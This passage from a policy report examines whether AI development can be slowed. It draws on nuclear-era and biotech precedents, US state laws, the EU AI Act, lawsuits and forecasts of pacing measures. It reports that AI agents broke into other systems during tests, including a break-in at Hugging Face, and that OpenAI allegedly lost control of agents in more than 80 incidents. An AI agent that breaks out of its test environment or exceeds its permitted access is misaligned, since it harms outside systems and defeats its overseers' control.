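| Nvidia | Future chip sales | Huang dismisses the risks but signed the voluntary White House accord |
| Google and Microsoft | Returns on data centres and long contracts | Leaders voiced support; spending stayed very high |
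| Meta and Amazon | Much the same | Did not join the September call; spending at record levels |
| Investors behind Leading the Future | Value of their AI holdings | Want light national rules that override state laws |

Those who profit from the volume of AI development, such as chip makers and some investors, resist brakes most strongly. Developers resist less than the money committed would suggest, provided that a brake lets them keep selling and also binds their rivals. Lenders have a lot to lose but have been much less prominent in the debate.

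The spending figures are reliable because they come from company accounts and the Federal Reserve. The evidence about what companies would do under pressure is much weaker. The June block went ahead despite record investment, but it was brief and left every data centre running. No bill that would seriously limit training has come to a vote, so company leaders have been able to support a slowdown without losing anything. The draft SAFE AI Act includes something close to the speed limit Amodei says he wants. If Congress takes it up in 2027, Anthropic's and OpenAI's lobbying reports should be better evidence of their willingness to slow down than their leaders' statements in September.

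## What happened with earlier dangerous technologies

No government has had to decide whether to stop AI developers when AGI was clearly within reach, but governments faced similar decisions over atomic weapons, missile defences and nuclear power. In each case, officials' willingness to hold back changed as the technology came close or its danger became clear.

### Atomic weapons in 1946

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met Churchill and Roosevelt in 1944 and urged them to open talks with the Soviet Union on controlling atomic energy, because he expected an arms race. He failed to persuade them. International control became official American policy within months of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) attributes this partly to the shock of the bomb and partly to the terrible war that had just ended, which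 made politicians consider ideas they would normally have dismissed as naive.

A group led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer produced the most detailed American plan in March 1946. The plan would have given a United Nations authority ownership of the world's uranium mines and of every plant that could make bomb material. The authority would have spread its plants among several countries so that none would be defenceless if the arrangement collapsed.

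President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan, and Baruch made it tougher. He wanted swift punishment for violators, no Security Council veto on atomic matters, and a survey of Soviet resources before the United States revealed anything comparable. On June 14 he told delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries destroy all atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, when only the United States had any. Each side wanted the other to give up its advantage first. In December the Soviet Union and Poland abstained in the final vote on Baruch's plan, which ended its chances.

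Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined" because so many things stood in the way. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and opposed foreign inspectors. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have looked to him like a threat to his state's survival. By mid-1946 American officials had also lost hope of an agreement and were negotiating for propaganda purposes. Neither country slowed its weapons work during the talks.

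Aschenbrenner hopes that a country about two years ahead in AI could use part of its lead to work on safety. The United States tested an atomic bomb four years before the Soviet Union did, and kept building bombs during that lead. Many officials expected the monopoly to last much longer, so they saw less need for a deal with the Soviets. In 1948, a year before the first Soviet test, General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wrote that Soviet industry used axle grease where American industry used fine lubricating oils.

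### The hydrogen bomb

Truman announced the Soviet atomic test on September 23, 1949. Within two weeks, Lewis Strauss, a member of the US Atomic Energy Commission, urged an intensive effort to build the hydrogen bomb, a weapon that might be hundreds of times as powerful as existing atomic bombs. The commission consulted its scientific advisory committee, which Oppenheimer chaired.

The General Advisory Committee (1949) thought that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years, and all its members hoped that the world could avoid it. Six wanted the United States to commit unconditionally not to build the bomb, which they feared might become a weapon of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the United States to invite other countries to join it in pledging not to build one. They argued that outsiders could probably detect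 a test, and that the United States had enough atomic bombs to retaliate against any country that broke the pledge. In the same report, the committee called for more atomic weapons for battlefield use, so it was not against atomic weapons in general.

Truman decided to go ahead with the hydrogen bomb on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and concluded that he had no choice. In his public *Statement by the President on the Hydrogen Bomb* (Truman Library, 1950), he promised to continue the work until there was a satisfactory plan for international control.

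McGeorge Bundy, President Kennedy's former national security adviser, examined the decision in The New York Review of Books in 1982. He thought Truman had chosen correctly between racing and holding back alone, but that nobody had shown him a third option, which was to agree with the Soviet Union not to test hydrogen bombs. Neither country could be sure its bomb worked without testing it, and each could detect the other's tests from outside, so the agreement would have needed no inspectors. Fermi and Rabi had proposed something similar, but their advice was secret and they didn't lobby for it, and Truman was determined to decide before a public debate could start.

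Bundy also discusses the physicist Herbert York's finding that the United States could have waited until the first Soviet hydrogen test and still caught up safely. Bundy found this persuasive technically but not politically, because a president who held back and then saw a Soviet breakthrough would have suffered terrible political damage. A pause can therefore be safe but still too politically risky for a leader to attempt.

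Officials became even less willing to stop as the hydrogen bomb got closer to completion. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush, who had directed American science during the war, privately urged Secretary of State Dean Acheson to try for an agreement before the first test. Acheson thought the project had too much momentum, and nobody asked Truman to delay the test to allow time for an agreement. The United States exploded its first hydrogen device on November 1.

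The hydrogen bomb is the case that best fits the view that resistance to brakes hardens near AGI. But the Soviet atomic test probably did more to harden American opinion than American progress did, since nobody knew how to build a hydrogen bomb in 1949. Officials might have been more patient if the Soviets had been further behind, even with the weapon just as close.

### The treaties of 1963 and 1972

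Governments became more willing to restrain nuclear testing after it had visibly hurt people. In 1954, fallout from an American test in the Pacific reached a Japanese fishing boat, and radiation contributed to the death of one crew member. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) describes how fear of fallout spread around the world. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing in late 1958 while they negotiated, but the Soviet Union resumed in September 1961, during a crisis over Berlin. The nuclear powers carried out a record 178 tests in 1962, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 40* (Kimball and Boese).

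The main obstacle to a complete ban was that an underground test can look like an earthquake. Kennedy wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors and was willing to consider as few as five visits a year. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had offered two or three but later refused any. He wrote in his memoirs that inspectors would have discovered how weak his country was. A government that is behind can therefore have a reason to refuse inspections even if it isn't cheating.

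The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders more eager for an agreement. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, recalled that it left Kennedy more devoted to arms control than any other president he had known, according to the Nuclear Museum. The two sides still disagreed about inspections, so negotiators left underground tests out of the treaty. The United States had suggested a partial ban in 1959, so a solution was ready when the crisis made leaders want one, as in Kingdon's theory. Negotiators finished the treaty in less than two weeks in July 1963, and the Senate approved it 80 to 19.

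The 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout but did little to slow weapons development. Kennedy won the support of his military chiefs by promising an aggressive program of underground tests and more money for the weapons laboratories. Kimball and Boese note that public pressure for a complete ban then eased because the most visible tests had stopped. Similarly, if a government restricted the AI products that frighten people most, voters could lose interest in limits on training.

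The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 restrained a technology that was just becoming usable. The United States and the Soviet Union each feared that the other might dare to strike first if it could shoot down incoming missiles. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had rejected limits on missile defences, which he saw as purely protective. Five years later the two countries agreed to have no more than two sites each, with up to 100 interceptors per site.

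By then many American officials had concluded that the Soviet Union could overwhelm any defence by adding warheads, probably at lower cost. Residents of several American cities had protested plans to put nuclear-armed interceptors near their homes, and in 1969 the Senate had split evenly over whether to continue the program. Satellites could also photograph the large radars that a national defence would need, so neither country had to admit inspectors.

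The treaty lasted 30 years, until the United States withdrew in 2002. It is the best example of rivals agreeing to hold back as a technology came close, but both sides doubted that the technology they gave up would work. In the same negotiations, they put no limit on fitting several warheads to one missile, which did work, and their arsenals kept growing.

### Nuclear power after the accidents

Civilian nuclear power was much less tied to military rivalry, but it had attracted a great deal of investment. In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. It released little radiation, but the US regulator stopped licensing new plants for months and then demanded expensive safety changes. American utilities ordered no more reactors for about three decades.

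People overstate the accident's role in this. Utilities had ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975 and two in 1978. Demand for electricity was growing more slowly after the 1973 oil crisis, and construction and borrowing had become more expensive. The accident mainly made it harder for a declining industry to recover.

Plants that were already well under way were much harder to stop. Many of them opened in the 1980s, and American nuclear output more than doubled between 1979 and 1990. Sunk investment usually protected a reactor, but not when local government could effectively veto it. On Long Island, a utility spent about $6 billion on the Shoreham plant, which never went into commercial operation because county and state officials refused to cooperate on evacuation plans.

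The Chernobyl explosion of April 1986 was far worse, and countries reacted very differently. Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, and Italy had closed its last reactors by 1990. France, which already got most of its electricity from nuclear power, kept its reactors running. This difference fits Collingridge's dilemma, since Italy had little nuclear power to replace, while France would have had to rebuild its electricity system.

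### Editing human embryos

Scientists have also restrained a technology that had no military use. In 2015 an international summit concluded that it would be irresponsible to create gene-edited babies until researchers had settled questions of safety and society had broadly agreed. Changes made in an embryo could pass to later generations. In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison, and China later made the practice a crime.

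Restraint on embryo editing became stronger after someone broke it. But it also required little sacrifice, because parents can already avoid passing on most serious inherited diseases by screening embryos, and no government expected to lose a war by waiting. Start-ups began raising money for research on embryo editing in 2025, so restraint may become harder to maintain if customers appear.

### Two explanations of the wider pattern

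The political scientist Nathan Sears asked why governments so often fail to take exceptional measures against threats to all of humanity. His dissertation, whose abstract appears in the memorial post *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, covers atomic control in the 1940s, the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and AI. Using securitization theory, Sears argued that the great powers may agree on exceptional measures if they come to see a technology as a danger to humanity, but that when each sees a danger to its own nation, fear of the rival outweighs fear of the technology. He thought the outcome depended on how stable the balance of power was, which groups had influence at home, and what leaders believed.

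Truman's question about the Russians is a clear example of the fear that a rival will win. The Biological Weapons Convention shows that a shared promise may not be enough to restrain governments. The treaty included no inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons program after signing it.

*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026) builds on Sears's work to explain why countries still have nuclear weapons. When the bomb was new, Truman was only half persuaded that it required extraordinary measures, and Stalin seems never to have considered the idea. By the time most people recognized the danger, countries had come to rely on the weapons for their defence. The author's summary, *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in*, adds that many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war might well kill them, but most did not name it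 among their country's biggest problems. Gallup's figures on AI show a similar gap between worry and priorities.

Matthijs Maas, a legal scholar who works on AI governance, thinks people are too pessimistic about restraint because they remember the dangerous technologies that governments built and forget those they dropped. His examples in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022) include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programs that countries began or considered. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases, though he says many need further study. Some probably won't count as restraint, because a government that abandons a project that is too expensive or doesn't work hasn't shown that it would give up something useful because it was dangerous.

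### What separated the successes from the failures

| Case | Rivalry | Visible harm | Could a rival or regulator check? | Money at stake | Willingness to hold back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic control, 1946 | Growing | Two destroyed cities | Only with intrusive inspections | Mostly government money | Rose, then collapsed |
| Hydrogen bomb, 1949–52 | Intense | None from this weapon yet | Probably, by detecting tests | Mostly government money | Fell |
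| Partial test ban, 1963 | Intense, but easing | Fallout, and a near war | Yes, without inspectors | Weapons laboratories, which got more money | Rose, but only for visible tests |
| Missile defence, 1972 | Strong | None | Yes, by satellite | Defence contracts | Rose |
| Nuclear power after 1979 | Little | Two major accidents | Yes, easily | Very large, though orders had already fallen | Rose in some countries |
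| Embryo editing after 2018 | Little | One scandal | Only partly, in private clinics | Small so far | Rose |

Visible harm did not guarantee restraint. The United States and the Soviet Union built up nuclear arsenals even after Hiroshima had shown what the weapons could do. Their rivalry did not rule out restraint either, since in 1963 and 1972 they agreed to limits that each could check from outside the other's territory and that took little military strength from either. A limit on the hydrogen bomb could also have been checked from outside, but hardly anyone in Washington thought it would sacrifice so little strength.

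The timing of the cases favors the pessimists. Most of the successes dealt with things that people had already built or done. In 1946 and 1949, officials considered giving up a weapon that might be decisive before a rival had it, and they chose to build. Missile defence is a partial exception, since neither side yet had a nationwide system. If governments expect the first country to reach AGI to dominate the others, the failures of 1946 and 1949 are the closest matches.

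None of these cases involved restraining an industry as large and fast-growing as AI. American reactor orders had collapsed before Three Mile Island, so when regulators tightened the rules afterward, companies already had doubts about building more. AI companies, by contrast, are still increasing their investment.

### How AI differs

Most of the differences that Zaidi and Dafoe list would make AI harder to restrain than atomic weapons. Private companies lead its development, and it already has uses throughout the economy. The danger of an AI accident is harder to picture than that of a bomb. Extra warheads add little once a country can retaliate, but there is no obvious point at which better AI stops being valuable. Maas adds that governments found it easier to drop projects that were controlled by a single institution and needed years of work before they produced anything profitable. AI,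 however, is built by many organizations, and they can sell each improvement.

A few differences from these earlier cases may make AI easier to restrain. Zaidi and Dafoe think today's great powers know more about one another than the United States and the Soviet Union did in 1946, and have less directly opposed interests. AI policy is also much more public than the hydrogen bomb decision was. Truman could decide before most voters knew there was a decision to make, whereas a president deciding about AGI would face legislators, companies and campaigners who had been arguing about it for years. The government's secret request to pause code-breaking research shows that this advantage could shrink if security agencies take over more of the decisions.

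### Why the cases don't give a probability

Governments or scientists ended up more restrained in four of the six cases in the table. That doesn't mean the chance of restraint on AI is two in three, because the share depends almost entirely on which cases someone chooses and how much restraint they require. If the 1963 treaty counts as a failure because weapons development continued underground, the share falls to half. If all of Maas's candidates count as successes, it rises above 95%.

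The cases also influenced one another. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the early nuclear period is in some ways a single observation, since one large shock could have changed how it ended. Acheson, Oppenheimer and David Lilienthal, who chaired the Atomic Energy Commission, had all shaped the American plan of 1946, and all three advised on the hydrogen bomb in 1949. That autumn, according to Bundy, Oppenheimer warned a colleague that any proposal less binding than the 1946 plan would cause too much dissent to win approval in time. The first failure may therefore have helped cause the second, so they are weaker evidence than two independent failures would be.

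## How strong the brakes have been and whether late ones can work

The 1963 test ban ended the nuclear tests that people could see, but weapons development continued through underground testing. Most of the AI rules that states and the European Union had in force by December 2026 similarly let development continue. They require developers to describe their safety work and report accidents, but few require any delay. New York's pause on permits for large data centres does delay builders, but it does not regulate the models themselves.

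### What the state laws require

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model and places its heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must tell the state about a serious safety incident within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The largest fine is $1 million per violation.

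New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it did not yet bind anyone in early December.

Winter and Bullock describe both as transparency laws. Neither sets a level of danger above which a company must stop. If a company promises in its SB 53 plan to withhold a dangerous model, releasing that model could break the law, but the company can rewrite the plan if it publishes its reasons.

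Legislators in both states had approved stronger bills. California's SB 1047 would have prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. The RAISE Act contained a similar prohibition when the New York legislature passed it in June 2025, but Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the prohibition.

Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed SB 1047 but supported SB 53 a year later, partly because new "reasoning models" had impressed him. This looks like a small success for Barnett's theory, since better AI helped persuade a sceptic of regulation to accept a law, although that law doesn't slow anybody down. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Ball still argued that early rules lock in mistakes, because nobody yet knows what they will have to govern. He made an exception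 for transparency rules, which he thinks would help in almost any future.

### Attempts to override the states

A Senate vote in July 2025 stopped one attempt to block state AI laws. On December 11, 2025, Trump tried again with an executive order telling the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. The order also put some federal broadband money at risk for states whose laws the administration considered onerous. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so this plan works only if judges agree or states back down. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the order.

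Congress could override the states directly, as several of the 2026 federal drafts would. Amodei wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", in a passage Mowshowitz quotes. Mowshowitz would let Congress override state rules on issues like deepfakes and content labels, but not on frontier models.

Federal preemption would remove very little braking power today, because the state laws it targets hardly slow anyone. Its larger effect would be to restrict what states could do next. If Congress adopted a three-year override early in 2027, like the one Obernolte and Trahan drafted, states might be unable to impose a real limit on frontier developers until 2030.

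### What Europe can do

The EU AI Act goes further than either state law. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have had to document them and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. For the first year, the European Commission could not punish developers that ignored these duties. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month.

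The power to restrict sales could become a strong brake on release in one of the world's largest markets, but developers could still train the same model and sell it elsewhere.

Other parts of the Act have been delayed. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, and European lawmakers later agreed to a delay. Those duties mostly concern how organisations use AI, so postponing them does little to loosen the rules for frontier developers.

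The new powers may soon face their first real test. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as this month, after their AI agents broke into other systems during tests. The Act exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think the exemption covers these tests. If they are right, the Commission could regulate the models a company sells but not the tests in which the break-ins happened.

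### What the courts might order

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16 over the July break-in at Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately leaves out or removes safeguards when it trains and experiments with models, and that it learned of the break-in only when Hugging Face told it, days later. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the complaint also alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, though it had made only 27 of them public.

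OpenAI's spokesperson replied that California's suit singled out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

Bonta could sue within four months of the attack because he relies on existing California laws against unfair competition and public nuisance, which were not written for AI. The fines may be tiny. He is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, so if a court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000. A court might count violations very differently, and Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. But the most important remedy would be an order to change how the company develops and tests its models, which the disclosure laws barely regulate. Such an order could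 slow development if OpenAI had to build better containment before running more experiments.

Four nonprofits went much further on November 12, when they asked a San Francisco judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). More precisely, the plaintiffs want to bar systems more capable than today's and to prevent AI systems from conducting or directing research into such systems on their own (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

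If a judge granted all of this, it would be the strongest policy brake any government had imposed on AI. It would also be extraordinary for one state judge to impose it on several of the country's most valuable companies, which would certainly appeal. The suit is perhaps more informative about the plaintiffs. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) lists the Alliance for Secure AI among them. In September the Alliance had found Sanders's bill too drastic and asked for something more measured, but seven weeks later it was asking a court for a halt.

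| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | What a developer must do | Limit on training or release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | None, beyond the company's own plan |
| New York's RAISE Act | Starts January 2027 | Much the same, with faster reporting | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Enforceable since August | Document models; assess and reduce serious risks | The Commission can restrict sales in the EU |
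| New York's data-centre pause | In force since July | Wait for certain state permits | Indirect, through computing power |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Awaiting a ruling | Nothing yet | Possible, if a judge orders changes to testing |
| The nonprofits' suit | Awaiting a ruling | Nothing yet | Would stop both |

A duty to disclose can still lead to a brake. Regulators who read incident reports may learn that a model is dangerous, and a company that must publish its risk assessment may hesitate to release a model if the assessment looks bad. But somebody has to act on the information, and neither state law clearly gives anyone the power to stop a training run.

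### How long a law takes

The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 but could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2026, five years and three months later. The original proposal contained no such rules. ChatGPT appeared 19 months after the proposal, and lawmakers had to write a new part of the law while negotiating the rest.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. The EU took longer than that to get from a proposal to enforcement.

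AI is also advancing faster than it did while the EU was legislating. METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, used this estimate to revise the AI Futures Project's forecasts. They all now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress much. They mean AI so good that a company would rather keep it and lose all its human researchers than give up AI and keep the best human team in the world.

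A law that started today and took as long as the EU's would become enforceable in early 2032. California's SB 53 took only about a year from introduction to taking effect, but if AI progress has doubled in speed, a year now brings as much of it as two years used to. Even if Congress passed the draft SAFE AI Act in January, most of its powers would take effect 18 months later, after these forecasters expect AI research to be automated, so its emergency halts might be the only part that mattered.

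These forecasters may be wrong about 2027, and they have already revised their forecasts more than once. In August, the most bullish of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, gave this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. If it arrives in 2032 instead, an ordinary law has time to work.

### Forecasts of binding limits

Forecasters have said more about regulation in general than about brakes. In April 2026, Winter and Bullock thought a data-centre moratorium and an international treaty prohibiting frontier AI development were equally unrealistic in the near future. They still look right about the treaty.

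The Mantic questions cover mandatory testing and licensing, not a pause in training. Licensing is closer to a policy brake than testing is, but it would be a weak one if every applicant received a licence within a week. A forecast that counts any testing rule adopted by 2028 could still come true after the milestone that Lifland and colleagues expect in 2027.

### What a block on release leaves running

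Even if a government quickly blocked the sale of a new model, only customers would have to wait, because the company could still use the model to write code, run experiments and help design the next one.

Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give an example of how a frontier company might divide its computing power. Research on making models more capable takes 64% and serving customers takes 19%. Safety filters, other research and idle machines account for most of the rest. A block on release would leave the 64% untouched and might even speed up development. If the company had no customers to serve and moved all of that 19% into making models more capable, the computing power for that work would rise by about 30%, from 64% to 83% of the total.

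That is an extreme case, because companies usually have older models to sell and can't fund research for long without income. But it shows why a short block on release, like the one in June, can hurt a company's customers without doing much about superintelligence.

*Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) compares two rules restricting AI research itself, a cap on its share of computing power and a lag before companies may use new models for it. In the post, elifland and romeo slightly prefer the cap and think the best policy would combine the two, because a cap works immediately while a lag has more effect later.

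Amodei now accepts that governments should be able to block companies from training and using AI models internally, as well as from selling them, under a defined procedure. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) agrees that governments should have this power but doubts that the procedure can avoid contested judgments, because the science of assessing AI risks is so immature.

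### Six weeks, or two to three days

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. In pretraining, a model learns by predicting enormous amounts of text, before further training teaches it to follow instructions and do tasks. Anthropic chose the delay, so it isn't a policy brake, but a government could order the same thing. Forecasters estimated the effect of Anthropic's delay the next day.

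Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining its next frontier Claude model appears to be genuine. It doesn't affect current customers, but the company moved more than 100 technical employees off work on advancing its models, according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026). Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted time to improve its security and the alignment of its models. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

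In the replies to *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might have just finished pretraining other models and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another answered that faking such a public statement would be risky, since an employee would probably expose it. Outsiders have no way to check whether the pause is real. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had complained about this lack of verification in September, when companies announced earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) that the world needed predictable, verifiable pacing that applied to all the leading developers.

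Lifland estimates that the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes the AI Futures Project forecasting model behind this estimate. The model combines computing power and better algorithms into one quantity, "effective compute", and estimates how much of it each milestone requires, using evidence such as the length of programming tasks that AI can complete and how much AI speeds up the companies' own engineers. As AI improves, it speeds up the research that improves it further.

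The forecasters then compare when a milestone arrives with and without the delay. Because nobody knows the right inputs, they do this for many possible futures and report the median difference. That difference is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models keep improving the algorithms that the run will use when it starts in January. Anthropic loses only the extra help the new model would have given during those six weeks.

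A simplified calculation shows how six weeks can shrink so much. Let r be the amount by which the missing model would have sped up research. If research otherwise continues at a steady pace, a delay of 42 days sets progress back by

42 × r / (1 + r) days

| Speed-up from the missing model (invented) | Setback from a six-week delay |
|---|---|
| 6% | 2.4 days |
| 25% | 8.4 days |
| 100% | 21 days |

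The group's own model is far more detailed, but a speed-up of about 6% would give a figure like theirs.

This way of counting assumes smooth progress. If a dangerous ability can appear only in the model Anthropic has delayed, it will also arrive six weeks late, unless a competitor gets there first. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low. But Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, find it plausible that companies could reach a superhuman AI researcher by further training the models they have already pretrained. If so, they wouldn't need a new pretraining run, and the delay might barely slow them down.

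Amodei and Lifland don't really contradict each other. Six weeks is a lot to give up when a rival is three months behind, but very little compared with the years of slowdown Lifland thinks the world needs.

### What a late brake could still do

Anthropic is also testing a rule that it wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable ones. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Forecasters have estimated the effects of these and some stronger measures.

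| Measure | Main assumption | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week delay to pretraining | Research continues | 2–3 days, to dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait | Applies throughout the period when AI speeds up its own development | About 2 weeks, to a superhuman AI researcher |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Starts January 2027; covers every improvement | About 2 months, to the same milestone |
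| Cap of 15% on computing power for capabilities research | Starts January 2027 | About a year, to the "intelligence explosion" |

The 14-day wait does more than the six-week delay because it applies to each new model and its effects build up. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37. They conclude that Amodei's plan would not provide the extra year or two he hoped for. Their results fit Lifland's, but both analyses used the same forecasting model, so the agreement is weak confirmation. The AI Futures Project also favors much stronger brakes than Amodei does, which gives it some reason to find his inadequate.

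Even so, these estimates suggest that a late brake can still work. The 15% cap would begin only months before these forecasters expect AI research to be automated, yet they think it would gain about a year. Rules on using new models may even have more effect near AGI, when AI does most of the research and each week without the newest model should set a developer back further than it does now. In the simplified calculation, the same six weeks without a new model set a developer back two days if the model would have added 6% to the speed of research, and three weeks if it would have doubled it.

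The government would have to be able to impose such a rule in time. The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could do so with little preparation, but *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement from July, says the world still lacks the tools to slow progress across the whole frontier. The two claims are compatible, because ordering a few American companies to move their computing power is much easier than checking what every country's developers are doing. But a brake on American companies alone could probably last only as long as their lead over China, which Lifland thinks is far too short.

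Rushed rules can also be bad. Winter and Bullock warn that a government with too little expertise may regulate harshly once everyone sees what is happening, and may hurt the industry without protecting the public. They add that rules are hard to change once adopted. A cap on research is simple enough that officials might get it roughly right in a hurry, though someone would still have to audit companies' reports of their computing power.

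A late brake also has to last. In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on limits to "perplexity", a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and not cross them until they understand AI behaviour better. Larsen and colleagues support the idea but point out that researchers could keep discovering better algorithms while the limit held. Companies would then have a stock of unused improvements that a spy could steal, or that the companies could use all at once when the limit ended. Most other brakes have a similar problem. For example, a company under a research cap keeps its chips and can return them to research the day the cap expires.

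Larsen and colleagues think a temporary limit is still worth having unless the later burst of progress does more harm than the extra time does good. That depends on what people do with the time. A year gained in 2027 would be valuable if governments used it to negotiate a lasting agreement or researchers used it to learn how to control these systems. If they did neither, the same models would arrive a year later and then improve faster.
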